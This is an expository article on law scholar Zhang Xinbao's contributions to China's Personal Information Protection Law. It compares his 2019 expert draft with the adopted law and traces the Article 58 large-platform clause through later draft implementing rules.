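# Zhang Xinbao and China's Personal Information Protection Law

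## Who Zhang Xinbao is and how the law was made

Zhang Xinbao (张新宝, born 1961) is a professor of civil law at Renmin University of China in Beijing. His reputation in data protection rests on his work on the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which China's legislature adopted on 20 August 2021. Before the official bill was public, he and Ge Xin published a complete model law. While the bill was before the legislature, he argued that the largest internet platforms should have special duties. He is also credited with editing an article-by-article commentary on the finished law. These works are scholarship and don't bind courts or regulators. The model law and the argument about platforms came before the PIPL was adopted, but it is hard to establish how much of either was incorporated into it.

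Zhang came to the subject from tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for harm. He worked at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research institution, and moved to Renmin in 2002. VIAF's library catalogue entry *Zhang, Xinbao* lists books under his name on privacy, the protection of reputation, torts committed over the internet, and European data protection rules. More recently he has turned to AI, and *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* (Zhang, 2024) discusses the personal information in the data that developers use to train generative models.

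The PIPL is China's first general statute on personal information. Earlier rules were scattered across the Cybersecurity Law, consumer law, criminal law and the Civil Code. The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), published in the legislature's gazette, contains the full text and four reports that officials gave while the bill was pending. The law applies to companies, state bodies, and foreign firms that sell to people in China or analyse their behaviour. For serious violations, a regulator can fine an offender up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

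### The official drafters and the timetable

NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on a website that tracks the legislature, identifies the bill's two drafters as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the Legislative Affairs Commission of the NPC Standing Committee. The cyberspace office belongs to the Communist Party and also operates under a state name, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Legislative Affairs Commission is the Standing Committee's permanent legal staff. Under Article 60 of the finished law, the national cyberspace authority coordinates enforcement, so one of the two drafters now leads in applying the law.

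They had an earlier attempt to build on, which the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua described in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), an interview published by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The State Council's Informatization Office commissioned his team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2003. The team finished an experts' draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes the following year. Zhou said the project then stalled because a government reorganisation in 2008 handed the work to a bureau inside a ministry, which had less drive behind it, and because before about 2010 cloud computing and big data had not yet caused enough trouble to make a law urgent. According to NPC Observer, the law was still in the Standing Committee's plan for the 2008–2013 term, but only in Category II, roughly the bills to keep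 working on until they are ready.

The law moved up to Category I in the plan of 7 September 2018, and the two official drafters began work that year. Dong, Guo and Dong (2020) write in a law-firm briefing, *The Personal Information Protection Law (Draft) was Promulgated for Public Consultation*, that the Standing Committee's leadership put the bill into the 2020 work plan in December 2019. In *Draft civil code emphasizes personality rights*, Zhang Yangfei (2020) relayed a report by the state news agency Xinhua, dated 14 May 2020, that the first draft was complete. The English translation of Zhang Xinbao and Ge's model law had appeared in October 2019, when the official drafters had been at work for at least nine months.

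Liu Junchen, a deputy head of the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the first draft, which had 70 articles, to the Standing Committee on 13 October 2020. The legislature put it online for comment on 21 October. Between readings, a bill goes to the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, which collects objections and revises the bill. That committee presented a second draft on 26 April 2021, which included the first version of the special duties for large platforms, and a third on 17 August. It reported more amendments on 19 August, and the Standing Committee passed the law the next day, with 74 articles. The law took effect on 1 November 2021.

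### How a scholar can feed into a bill

A professor has no vote in this process but can research the question with state money, write a rival bill, publish articles, attend the drafters' meetings or send in comments, as anyone can. Public documents indicate that Zhang did the first three.

According to the editorial note at the head of *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (Zhang and Ge, 2019), Zhang was lead expert of a major project at Renmin's law school on legislative questions of internet security. The National Social Science Fund, the state's main grant-maker for the social sciences, funded the project. The project number begins with 14, which usually marks a 2014 award, so the project probably predates the official drafting by about four years. The funding was an academic grant, not a commission from the people who wrote the bill.

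The model law came out of that project. Writing full-length bills is an established practice among scholars in China, and Zhou's team had written one on the same subject in 2005. Zhang and Ge said theirs was meant to provide "reference for legislation" and printed an email address for criticism. It had no official status, and none of the four reports in the gazette mentions it.

Zhang's journal articles are the other well-documented route by which his ideas could have reached the drafters. Zhou (2020), in *个人信息保护的法律定位*, an article on where personal information protection belongs in the legal system, cites a 2019 study by Zhang of the personal information clause in the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which became the opening part of the Civil Code. Yin (2025), in *个人信息守门人的角色定位与制度机理*, a study of the platform clause, notes that Zhang was already drawing on European proposals for large platforms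 while the PIPL was being drafted. Articles like these were available to the drafters, who may or may not have read them.

The official side of the process is much harder to trace. The following account comes from the NPC Standing Committee's gazette, which contains no scholars' names. Liu told the Standing Committee in October 2020 that the drafters had commissioned an expert group, which gathered Chinese and foreign legislation and produced a research report. After the first reading, officials met experts, companies and deputies, and travelled to Beijing, Shenzhen and Hunan to hear local views. After the second reading, they met experts, companies and people from the courts. On 28 July 2021 the Legislative Affairs Commission invited deputies, scholars, local officials and firms to judge whether the bill was workable and well timed, and it adopted some of their suggestions.

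No official document places Zhang in the expert group or at any of these meetings, so the claim that he "took part in drafting" the PIPL needs a source other than the gazette. But the absence of his name is only weak evidence that he wasn't involved, because Zhou's name is missing too, and DigiChina's interviewer addressed Zhou both times as an expert involved in the legislative process.

The reports usually attribute changes to several broad groups at once, such as "some Standing Committee members", "departments", "experts" and "the public". One exception is the China Consumers Association, which the report of 19 August credits with the rule that consumer organisations may sue on behalf of many victims. The reports never credit a scholar by name. Under the first draft's rule on damages, a company that proved it was not at fault could have its liability reduced or lifted. From the second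 draft on, a company must pay unless it can prove it was not at fault. This change concerns tort law, Zhang Xinbao's own field, but the committee credited it to Standing Committee members, local governments, departments, experts and companies, a list too broad to show whether he contributed. In *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, a study of the right to personal information, the constitutional lawyer Zhang Xiang (2022) argues that the legislative materials also do not adequately explain a bigger change, the late addition of the words "in accordance with the Constitution" to Article 1.

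Public comment at least leaves some record, because commenters can publish what they sent. USCBC's *美中贸易全国委员会关于《中华人民共和国个人信息保护法（草案二次审议稿）》的反馈意见* (2021), a submission by the US-China Business Council on behalf of more than 240 companies, strongly urged the legislature to delete Article 40's requirement to store certain data inside China. Article 40 of the adopted law still has that requirement, so even a signed and dated submission shows only that somebody took part. No comparable submission by Zhang is on the public record.

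Zhou is the better-documented participant. He had a government commission the first time, and DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Adds Platform Self-Governance, Solidifies CAC's Role*, an analysis of the second draft, calls him an influential figure in developing the law. He disagreed with many civil lawyers about what the law should do. In 2020 he argued that control over personal information is a new right under public law, which the PIPL should create, and that civil lawyers had confused matters by grouping it with privacy and describing it in the old vocabulary of private rights. Others were advising as well. *Translation* (Lu 2020), an essay on the PIPL and the Data Security Law by the cyberspace policy scholar Lu Chuanying, set out the difficulties facing the drafters of both. Because several experts were involved and they did not all agree, a resemblance between the PIPL and any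 one scholar's proposal could have more than one explanation.

### Personal information, handler, consent

Three terms carry most of the law, and two of them are easy to misread in English.

Article 4 defines *personal information* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, in electronic or any other form. Because the person need only be identifiable, a record of someone's movements with no name attached is personal information if someone can work out whose movements they are. The definition excludes anonymised information, but only if nobody can identify the person or restore the original. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the key, it has only de-identified the records, and the law still applies to them. *Processing* is defined just as broadly and runs from collection to publication. The final text adds deletion, which the first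 draft did not list.

A *handler* is the organisation or individual that decides for itself why and how to process personal information. Most of the duties in the PIPL fall on handlers. If a shop hires a cloud company to store its customer records, the shop is the handler and the cloud company is an "entrusted party". The cloud company must follow the contract, protect the data and help the shop comply with the law.

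Translating the Chinese term, 个人信息处理者, can confuse readers. It literally means a processor of personal information, and Dong and colleagues translate it as "processor". But in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor is the hired party, the cloud company in this example, and the party that decides is the "controller". DigiChina chose "handler" to keep readers from mixing the two up. According to Zhou, an early draft of the Civil Code used "controller", and the legislature changed the word before adoption.

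Article 13 gives seven legal grounds for processing personal information, and a handler needs at least one. The first is consent. The others include necessity for a contract with the person, legal duties, public health emergencies, news reporting in the public interest, and reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public. Under the general rule, a handler with one of these other grounds does not need consent. A ground for managing employees was added only at the third reading, and two days later the committee narrowed it to processing under lawful workplace rules and collective agreements. The list has no counterpart to the GDPR's flexible ground of "legitimate interests", which many European companies use, so Chinese handlers rely on consent more often.

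Valid consent must be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. If the purpose, the method or the type of information changes, the handler must ask again. People can withdraw consent, and the handler must give them a convenient way to do it. Withdrawal does not affect what the handler has already lawfully done. A handler may not turn a customer away for refusing consent unless the information is necessary for the product or service.

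A handler that relies on consent needs *separate consent*, beyond ordinary consent, to pass information to another handler, publish it, send it abroad, or process sensitive information such as health records and fingerprints. Dong and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the term was new to Chinese statute law and that the draft left its meaning unclear. Article 73 of the adopted law defines four terms, but separate consent is not one of them.

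## The model law Zhang co-wrote before the official draft

Zhang and Ge's model law is a complete bill of 106 articles in nine chapters. The first three chapters contain general provisions, principles and basic institutions. The next two, one on businesses and one on government departments, contain half the articles. The remaining chapters deal with supervision, remedies, penalties and definitions. Zhang and Ge planned to publish a revised version with Renmin University Press, with their reasons for it. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2021), a guide to texts on the PIPL, describes the draft as indicative of the policy debates that led up to the official process.

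The same project republished the English translation without editing or checking it, and two mistakes change the meaning. In English, Article 2 covers Chinese citizens' information processed "within the borders" of China, while the Chinese text covers information processed outside China. Articles 35, 36 and 38 of the translation seem to regulate the "foreign provision" of information, but the Chinese phrase, 对外提供, means giving it to any outside party, including another company in the same city.

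### Strengthening both ends

Zhang and Ge call their guiding idea 两头强化、三方平衡, roughly "strengthen both ends, balance three parties". They want the law to protect sensitive personal information more strongly and allow more use of ordinary personal information. They expect this to balance the interests of the people the information describes, the businesses that use it, and the state. Under Article 103, information is sensitive if it touches the core of someone's privacy, or if a leak or abuse could endanger the person's safety or property or lead to discrimination. All other personal information is ordinary.

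The distinction usefully spares businesses from handling a delivery address under the same rules as a medical record, but ordinary information can become revealing in bulk. A year of supermarket receipts may show that a customer is pregnant or diabetic, even though a single receipt reveals little. The definition handles this better than a fixed list would because it depends on the harm that could follow, but a business still has to notice when its ordinary records have become sensitive.

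The articles carry out the first half of the idea only weakly. Article 21 provides for "special protection" of sensitive information, and Article 31 requires businesses to tell people when they are collecting it. But the legal grounds in Article 30 are the same for sensitive and other information, and no general rule requires a stronger form of consent for sensitive information. The PIPL is stricter, since its Articles 28 and 29 require a specific purpose, sufficient necessity, strict protective measures and separate consent.

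The PIPL is stricter than Zhang and Ge's expert draft on ordinary information, though much less strict on sensitive information. For ordinary information, the expert draft lets a business treat silence as consent to some new uses, while the PIPL requires fresh consent when the purpose changes. Article 1 of each text lists both the protection and the use of information as goals. Xu (2024) writes in *Balancing System and Practical Implementation of Personal Information Protection Law* that balancing the two remains difficult in practice.

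### Businesses, government departments and the regulator

The expert draft has separate rules for "information businesses" and "government departments", each with its own legal grounds, notice duties and individual rights. The PIPL has one set of rules for all handlers and a section, Articles 33 to 37, that adjusts them for state organs.

The two chapters repeat a lot, but they gave Zhang and Ge room to regulate how government departments handle data. Under Article 70, for example, a city transport office that wants passenger records from a ride-hailing company needs a basis in law or regulation, must go through a strict approval procedure, and has to notify the company in writing. It must also notify the passengers unless an exemption applies, such as those for criminal surveillance and intelligence gathering. The PIPL has no specific rule for such requests. Its Article 34 only requires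 state organs to follow the powers and procedures in other laws and to take no more data than their duties need.

The draft also requires departments to sort their information into three classes: shared with every department, shared on conditions, or not shared. The first class needs a basis in law or in central Party or State Council policy. A department that holds conditionally shared information has 10 working days to answer another department's request for it. Before opening a dataset containing personal information to the public, a department must assess the effects, hear outside opinions and get approval from the cyberspace office at its level. People can demand that a department stop using information it collected unlawfully, and the department has 20 working days to comply or explain its refusal. The PIPL has no such classes or deadlines, and it doesn't require outside opinions or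 the cyberspace office's approval before a department opens a dataset. But its general rules, which also apply to state organs, require a department to assess the impact before it publishes personal information or passes it to another handler, delete information it handled unlawfully, and give reasons if it refuses a person's request.

The official text moved further from such controls as it went through the legislature. In DigiChina's translation of the October 2020 draft, state organs had to notify people and obtain their consent, unless this would impede their duties or the law required secrecy. They also could not publish information or pass it on without consent or legal authority. The final law's section on state organs keeps the duty to notify, with similar exceptions, but drops the consent requirement and the article on publication. It does require state organs to store personal information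 in China, which the expert draft did not.

Both texts put the national cyberspace authority in charge of coordination and leave other ministries responsible for their own fields. Neither creates an independent data protection authority like those EU law requires. Zhang and Ge wanted a standing conference of ministries and an expert committee to advise the regulator, but the PIPL provides for neither.

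### Legal grounds and consent

Article 30 of the expert draft lists six grounds on which a business may process personal information. Most have a counterpart in Article 13 of the PIPL.

| Ground | Expert draft, Article 30 | PIPL, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | Yes |
| Contract with the person | Yes | Yes |
| Managing employees | No | Yes, under lawful workplace rules and collective contracts |
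| Legal duty | Yes | Yes |
| Order from a government department | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Protecting people or property | Major interests, if consent is hard to obtain | Emergencies, including public health emergencies |
| News reporting in the public interest | No | Yes |
| Information already lawfully public | Yes | Yes |
| Other grounds in laws and regulations | Not listed | Yes |
| Legitimate interests | No | No |

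The last row is the most important for companies. Under the GDPR, a company can process data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. A bank might rely on this to screen payments for fraud. Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021) notes that companies in China had long lobbied for such a ground, for example to prevent fraud, and that later regulations could still add one.

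The fact that both texts leave it out is poor evidence of a link between them. The Cybersecurity Law and the Civil Code had centred on consent, as Future of Privacy Forum explains, so the omission followed existing Chinese practice. Zhang and Ge also made up for the gap by loosening the consent requirement. Under the last paragraph of their Article 33, a person who gives information to a business without valid consent is treated as having consented to its collection, provided that giving it was reasonable in the circumstances. The PIPL has no such rule, and its requirement that consent be voluntary, explicit and informed leaves little room for one.

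Article 33 of the model law is more exact than the PIPL about when consent is invalid. Under Article 33, consent is invalid if the business has in practice removed the chance to refuse, as in three listed cases: using a blanket clause in place of a list of the actual uses, making a contract conditional on consent to the handling of information it does not need, and burying the request among other terms without marking it clearly or offering a separate choice. Article 16 of the PIPL covers the second case by forbidding a handler to refuse service because someone does not consent to the handling of unnecessary information. For the other two, a court or regulator has to rely on the general conditions in Article 14 and the rules on separate consent.

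### Transfers abroad

Zhang and Ge left companies much of the judgement about exporting information. Under Article 54, a business that needs to send information abroad assesses the transfer itself, considering whether it is necessary, the kind and amount of information, and the recipient's security. It may go ahead if it believes there is no major risk to the people concerned. Under Article 56, the cyberspace authority draws up a list of countries with equivalent protection, and a business sending information to those countries only has to keep records.

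Corporate groups get an exemption too. A German carmaker's Chinese subsidiary could send customer records to headquarters without an assessment if it promised that headquarters would apply the same rules, accepted legal responsibility and filed the arrangement with the authorities.

The PIPL gives the state a larger role in controlling transfers abroad than the expert draft does. To send personal information out of China, a handler must pass a government security assessment, obtain certification, sign the regulator's standard contract or meet another condition set by law or by the regulator. The PIPL has no exemption for corporate groups and no list of approved countries, although Article 12 refers to mutual recognition of standards. Operators of critical infrastructure and handlers above a volume set by the regulator must also store their data in China. The Cybersecurity Law already required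 this of infrastructure operators, but the expert draft contains no general storage rule for businesses. The expert draft also lacks the PIPL's blacklist of foreign organisations and its countermeasures against countries that discriminate against China.

The two texts are closer on foreign police and courts, since both require official approval before a company hands data over to them. But Article 61 of the expert draft covers Chinese data held by a company's branches, subsidiaries and data centres abroad, while Article 41 of the PIPL covers data stored in China.

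### Fines and damages

Both texts let regulators fine a company up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, but the amounts differ. In the expert draft, fines range from 1% to 5% of turnover within China. If a regulator decided to fine a company with domestic turnover of 10 billion yuan, the fine would be between 100 million and 500 million yuan. Violations of people's rights could lead to these fines even if they were not serious.

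Under the PIPL, the same company would face a fine of at most 1 million yuan for an ordinary violation, and only if it refused to correct the violation. In a serious case, the ceiling of 5% of turnover would also allow a fine of 500 million yuan if all the company's turnover was domestic, but there is no minimum. The alternative ceiling of 50 million yuan matters more to small companies, for which 5% of turnover might be very little. The PIPL is harsher on managers. In serious cases, it allows fines of up to 1 million yuan, compared with 100,000 yuan in the expert draft, and a possible ban from senior posts.

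Although Zhang specializes in damages, the draft says little about them. Article 99 states only that a business that causes harm bears civil liability according to law. The draft does not include the PIPL's rule that a handler must pay unless it proves it was not at fault, so the legislature did not get that rule from this text, whatever Zhang may have argued elsewhere.

### Which similarities point to the draft

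The closest match between the two texts is between Article 4 of the expert draft and Article 60 of the PIPL, which divide the work between the cyberspace authority, the ministries and local governments. The two articles are almost identical in Chinese, but both follow Article 8 of the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, with "personal information protection" in place of "network security". Article 1 of the expert draft names the Cybersecurity Law as one of its bases, and the official drafters told the NPC Standing Committee that they had turned experience with the same law into legal rules. Both groups could have taken the wording from that law independently, so the match is little evidence that the official drafters used the expert draft.

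Foreign law was another common model. Duan, Cai and Hu (2020), in *《个人信息保护法（草案）》浅析*, a law-firm note on the first official draft, trace that draft's definition of personal information, reach abroad, size of fines and legal grounds to the GDPR and other foreign laws. The expert draft differs on two of these points, including reach abroad. It protects Chinese citizens' information wherever it is processed, while the PIPL, like the GDPR, covers foreign companies that sell to people inside the territory or analyse their behaviour.

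The other difference is the definition of personal information. Wang Liming (2021), in *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, explains that the Civil Code defined it by whether it could identify a person, and that the PIPL also covers information *related to* a person. The expert draft uses only the identification test, in nearly the same words as the Cybersecurity Law.

The general list of topics is no better evidence. A decade earlier, Ge Hong (2009), in *中国における個人情報保護に関する立法の動向（一）*, described a bill by Chinese researchers that covered the regulator's powers, individual rights, transfers abroad, sensitive information and liability. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, writes that before the PIPL passed, scholars broadly agreed on protecting personal information and differed mainly over whether to do it through private or public law.

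A few similarities are harder to dismiss, especially the 5% ceiling on fines. The GDPR's ceiling is 4%, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 did not tie its fines for personal information violations to turnover. The official draft of October 2020 already included the 5% figure, a year after the English translation of Zhang and Ge's text appeared. But that draft paired it with a fixed sum, as the GDPR does, and left out Zhang and Ge's 1% minimum. Drafters who wanted to go a little beyond Europe could easily have chosen 5% on their own.

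Separate consent is another candidate. Article 33 of the expert draft contains the phrase "separate consent option" (单独的同意选项), and "separate consent" (单独同意) was new to Chinese statute law when it appeared in the official draft. But the two texts require it in different situations. Zhang and Ge wanted a separate choice whenever a business mixed its request with other terms, much as the GDPR requires such requests to be distinguishable from other matters. The PIPL requires separate consent for particular acts, such as publishing information or sending it abroad.

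The legislature's reports trace two other similarities to different sources. The expert draft had a ground for information that is already public, which the October 2020 list of grounds lacked. When the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee rewrote the rule on such information in August 2021, it told the NPC Standing Committee that it was aligning the bill with the Civil Code. Zhang and Ge's draft also let consumer associations sue on behalf of many victims, but the committee credited the China Consumers Association with that provision's addition to the bill.

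The vocabulary also counts against direct copying. Zhang and Ge's terms "information business", "information subject" and "government department" do not appear in the PIPL, which uses "handler", "individual" and "state organ" instead.

The legislature also passed over some of the draft's most distinctive proposals. The largest was a do-not-call registry, for which Zhang and Ge cite Singapore. People could register a phone number, and a business would have to check the registry before calling or texting to sell something. Each check would be valid for 30 days. Marketing emails would need prior consent or a request, and every call, text or email would need an easy way to opt out. The PIPL has only a general rule on marketing through automated decisions. Several smaller proposals are missing too:

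- a right to make platforms and search engines remove or unlink inaccurate, outdated or harmful personal information, if no public interest is involved
- a one-month deadline for telling people that a business has obtained their information from someone else, as in the GDPR
- a duty on businesses to register surveillance equipment with the local police before using it
- a power to freeze the assets of foreign companies that seriously violate the law, which the Cybersecurity Law already provided for attacks on critical infrastructure

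## Special duties for large platforms

In 2021, Zhang proposed in the journal *Comparative Law Research* that the law should make internet "gatekeepers", such as app stores, supervise how the apps that depend on them handle personal information. The PIPL has a clause of this kind, Article 58, which scholars call the gatekeeper clause. It gives the largest internet platforms four duties that other handlers of personal information don't have.

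### Why app stores should supervise apps

Zhang's argument, as Yin recounts it, began with the many apps that were handling personal information unlawfully. Regulators could not check every app and struggled to keep up with new problems. Large platforms could do more because they have technical control over the apps that run on them. Zhang concluded that the benefits of giving these platforms a legal duty outweighed the drawbacks.

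Yin adopts Zhang's short list of companies that are well placed to check apps. App stores can check the privacy policies of the apps they distribute. Mobile operating systems can check which permissions an app uses, such as access to location or contacts. Large apps can check the mini-programs, or small apps, that run inside them. If a torch app copied its users' contacts, for example, the app store could remove it and the operating system could block its access to the contact list, while a regulator would first have to find the app.

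China already used this approach before the PIPL. Yin, citing Zhang, calls it "proxy" regulation, in which the government appoints private companies to stop violations. The Cybersecurity Law and the laws on food and drugs required platforms of any size to act against serious violations. Some companies went further than the law required. Before the PIPL took effect, Alipay had rules against mini-programs that collected unnecessary information, resold it or gathered face data improperly. Its penalties ranged from a warning to ending the mini-program's service.

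But the approach gives a lot of power to companies with interests of their own. A phone maker with a music service might be quicker to find a serious violation in a rival's app than in its own. Yin accepts that platforms could abuse their power to make rules, and thinks regulators should review those rules and any major changes to them. A draft regulation on network data included such a review, but the final version left it out.

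### From three duties to four

The clause first appeared as Article 57 of the bill's second draft, in April 2021. According to Yin, the legislature added it on the advice of government departments and experts. In DigiChina's translation, it covered handlers "providing basic Internet platform services" that had many users and complex business models. It required them to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, stop serving businesses on their platforms that seriously broke personal information law, and regularly publish social responsibility reports.

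The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee added a duty to write platform rules in the third draft. In its last round of changes, it added a duty to build a compliance system and combined this with the duty to set up an outside body. Under the text that the NPC Standing Committee adopted, a platform must:

1. build a compliance system for protecting personal information, and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise that protection
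2. write platform rules, following the principles of openness, fairness and justice, that tell businesses on the platform how to handle and protect personal information
3. stop serving businesses on the platform that seriously violate the law in handling personal information
4. regularly publish social responsibility reports on personal information protection and accept public supervision.

These duties apply to handlers that provide "important" internet platform services, have a huge number of users and run complex types of business. The change from "basic" to "important" probably widened the clause, because "basic" suggests the app stores and operating systems on Zhang's list, while "important" could also describe a shopping site.

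The PIPL doesn't say how many users count as a huge number or which violations are serious. The second gap matters a lot to app makers, who can lose their business if a store removes their app. Yin suggests judging seriousness by factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the information, the purpose and the harm. The platform's response could then range from blocking a link to removing the app, depending on the violation. Yin also thinks regulators should call a platform in for talks before fining it, since heavy penalties could discourage it from supervising others. In 2025, more than three years after the law took effect, Yin wrote that most of its rules were working in practice but that Article 58 was an exception.

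### Zhang's part in the clause

The timing is weak evidence for crediting the clause to Zhang. The legislature received the second draft on 26 April 2021, and his article came out at about the same time, in the journal's third issue of the year. The drafters could have seen a manuscript or heard him speak, but no public document shows that they did. The official record does not name the "experts" whose advice the legislature took.

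Yin traces the earliest public statement of the thinking behind the clause to Yang Heqing, then deputy head of the economic law office in the Legislative Affairs Commission, one of the bill's two official drafters. At an academic conference in 2019, Yang called for private organisations to help protect personal information by regulating themselves. This is much more general than a proposal to make app stores supervise apps, so Zhang could still have influenced the details.

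But government ministries were working on those details too. On the same day in April 2021, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules on personal information in mobile apps. As Duan, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *简评《移动互联网应用程序个人信息保护暂行规定》（征求意见稿）*, a law-firm note, the draft gave separate duties to app developers, app stores, phone makers and others. It drew on about two years of official campaigns against apps that misused personal information. The ministries never finalised the draft, but it shows that they were already planning to use app stores and phone makers as supervisors when Zhang's article appeared.

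The clause may also have drawn on European proposals for large platforms. Zhang discussed these proposals in his article, but DigiChina noticed the clause's resemblance to them as soon as the second draft came out, and Yang later acknowledged it in a commentary on the law. Zhang may well have been one of the experts who recommended the clause, but by April 2021 the idea was common enough that the drafters could have written it without him.

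### The outside supervisory body

After the PIPL passed, Zhang published another article, in the journal *Oriental Law* in 2022, about the independent body that Article 58 requires. Yin cites it to support the point that a platform can go beyond the minimum of cutting off serious offenders and use its compliance system to supervise many small and medium-sized businesses. Yin also cites it to support the point that user numbers matter more than economic size when a law aims to stop a platform, or the businesses on it, from harming consumers.

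The supervisory body is somewhat like a company's independent directors. Yin reports that, according to Yang's commentary, the outside members should hold no other post in the company and have no ties that could affect their judgement. Tencent had tried something similar in December 2018, when it invited 14 experts and scholars to serve as "privacy observers". Zhou Hanhua, the scholar who led the 2005 experts' draft, reportedly supported the requirement because it would bring outside scrutiny to companies whose algorithms and practices lack transparency.

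The PIPL does not specify who chooses the supervisory body's members or what happens if the company ignores them. These gaps could make the body ineffective, because the company could choose members who are unlikely to challenge it.

### What makes a company a gatekeeper

Scholars disagree about which companies Article 58 should cover and what it should require of them, partly because they use the word "gatekeeper" differently. In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman used it for private firms, such as law firms and securities dealers, that can prevent misconduct by refusing a service the wrongdoer needs. In the EU's Digital Markets Act, it means companies that stand between businesses and their customers and could exploit that position to distort competition.

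Yin argues that Article 58 fits only Kraakman's meaning and that criteria from the Digital Markets Act don't belong in it. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* describes the EU test. A company needs, for example, annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, and at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. It must also provide a listed type of service, such as a search engine or an operating system, and meet the thresholds for three years in a row. Turnover and market value help to show whether a company dominates a market, but they are little help in judging whether it can stop a torch app from copying contacts.

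Zhang is among the scholars Yin criticises, and Yin cites his 2021 article as an example of work that borrowed antitrust-style tests, such as economic scale, network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join) and whether a platform is indispensable. But Yin's own definition of an "important" platform relies on Zhang's list of app stores, operating systems and hosts of mini-programs. The preference for user numbers that Yin takes from the 2022 article also fits Yin's position. Either Zhang changed his mind or the two disagree less than the criticism suggests.

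Zhou disagrees with Yin more fundamentally. He says Article 58 is only "half a gatekeeper clause" if it can't deal with a platform's own abuse of data. He would identify gatekeepers much as the EU does and use the clause to stop them from combining personal information across their services. A company with a messaging app and a shopping app, for example, could not use people's messages to choose which products to show them. The civil lawyer Cheng Xiao wants outside ethical supervision when large platforms develop technologies such as facial recognition and AI.

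Yin replies that such duties would conflict with the rest of the PIPL. Articles 22 and 23 let any handler share information with another if it meets the law's conditions, but some scholars want to restrict sharing between a gatekeeper and its affiliates even when people consent. Article 45 already lets people move their information to another company, so a special duty on gatekeepers to allow this would repeat it. Yin adds that China hasn't decided whether to adopt EU-style advance regulation of dominant platforms and shouldn't settle the question indirectly through a privacy clause.

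This is a good argument against turning Article 58 into competition law. Yin also claims that all four duties concern only the supervision of other businesses, which is less convincing. The duties to write platform rules and to stop serving offenders clearly do. But the outside body has to supervise "personal information protection", and that wording doesn't exempt the platform's own handling of its users' data.

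### The draft implementing rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on the outside body in September 2025. MLex's *China drafts rules for personal-data oversight committees for large platforms* (2025) links them to Article 58. According to Clifford Chance's *China consults on the Provisions on the Establishment of Personal Information Protection Supervision Committees* (2025), a platform would probably qualify if it had complex operations, more than 50 million registered or 10 million monthly active users, and data processing that materially affected national security or the economy. Its committee would need at least seven members, two-thirds of them independent outsiders. The committee could give the platform ten days to act on its opinions and report the platform to the local cyberspace office if the response was unsatisfactory.

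On 22 November, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security (2025) followed with a broader draft of general rules for large platforms, *大型网络平台个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）*. It used the same user numbers. Each platform would need a personal information protection officer from its management, who would have a veto over decisions on processing, according to a law-firm briefing (Cooley, 2025). The officer would have to be a Chinese national without permanent residence abroad and have at least five years' experience. In Geopolitechs' translation, regulators could also order an outside audit after an incident involving the information of more than a million people, or sensitive information about more than 100,000.

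On 7 August 2026 the Cyberspace Administration (2026) merged the two texts into *大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）*, which covers "large personal information handlers" whether or not they run a platform. The criteria are:

- handling the personal information of at least 10 million people
- providing an important network service, or running several kinds of business, that involves personal information
- having an important effect on national security, the economy, social stability or public health through that handling.

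Companies that believe they meet the criteria would have to apply for designation, and the regulator would publish a list.

Caixin Global's *China Proposes Independent Privacy Oversight Committees for Big Tech* (2026) describes the August draft as a further step in implementing the gatekeeper provision, but the draft also covers companies that Article 58 was not obviously written for. Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026) expects the draft to cover many companies in health care, finance and smart devices, many of which have no apps to supervise.

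The August draft drops the officer's veto and the nationality and experience requirements, but lets the officer report the company to the provincial cyberspace office if it ignores a compliance warning without good reason. The committee must still have at least seven members and a two-thirds majority of outsiders, and an outsider must now chair it. According to Reed Smith, regulators could order a company to dissolve a committee that wasn't doing its job. This would help if a company filled the committee with insiders' friends who were unlikely to object, though it could also make members wary of displeasing the regulator.

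Many of the new rules concern a company's own use of data. A company would have to store information from its Chinese operations in China, in a data centre whose legal representative or actual controller is a Chinese national. It would have to let people turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels it had attached to them. If it combined ordinary information and produced something sensitive, such as a supermarket chain inferring pregnancies from a year of receipts, it would have to protect the result as sensitive information. The regulator has therefore sided partly with each camp in the dispute over Article 58. It measures a platform's size by number of people rather than turnover or market value, as Yin would prefer, but it regulates the company's own conduct, as Zhou wanted.

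All three texts are consultation drafts. Comments on the August version closed on 7 September 2026, and Reed Smith expected the regulator to finalise it soon.

Neither the November draft nor the August draft's criteria mention AI services. A company with a popular chatbot could still qualify under the August criteria if it handled the personal information of 10 million people and the regulator considered its service important enough. Article 58 alone would be a weaker basis for including it, because a chatbot that only answers questions doesn't host other businesses. For a small AI developer, the more immediate effect of Article 58 is that a large app store must stop distributing its app if the app seriously violates the law on personal information.

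## Zhang's reading of the law and the rules that matter most for AI developers

The PIPL leaves important terms undefined, including the "reasonable scope" within which a company may use public information. Commentaries like the one credited to Zhang are therefore useful to lawyers, though they can't settle what those terms mean. The text and publication details of that commentary are not readily available, nor is any statement Zhang made when the law passed in August 2021, so his 2024 article on training data is the best evidence of how he reads the finished law.

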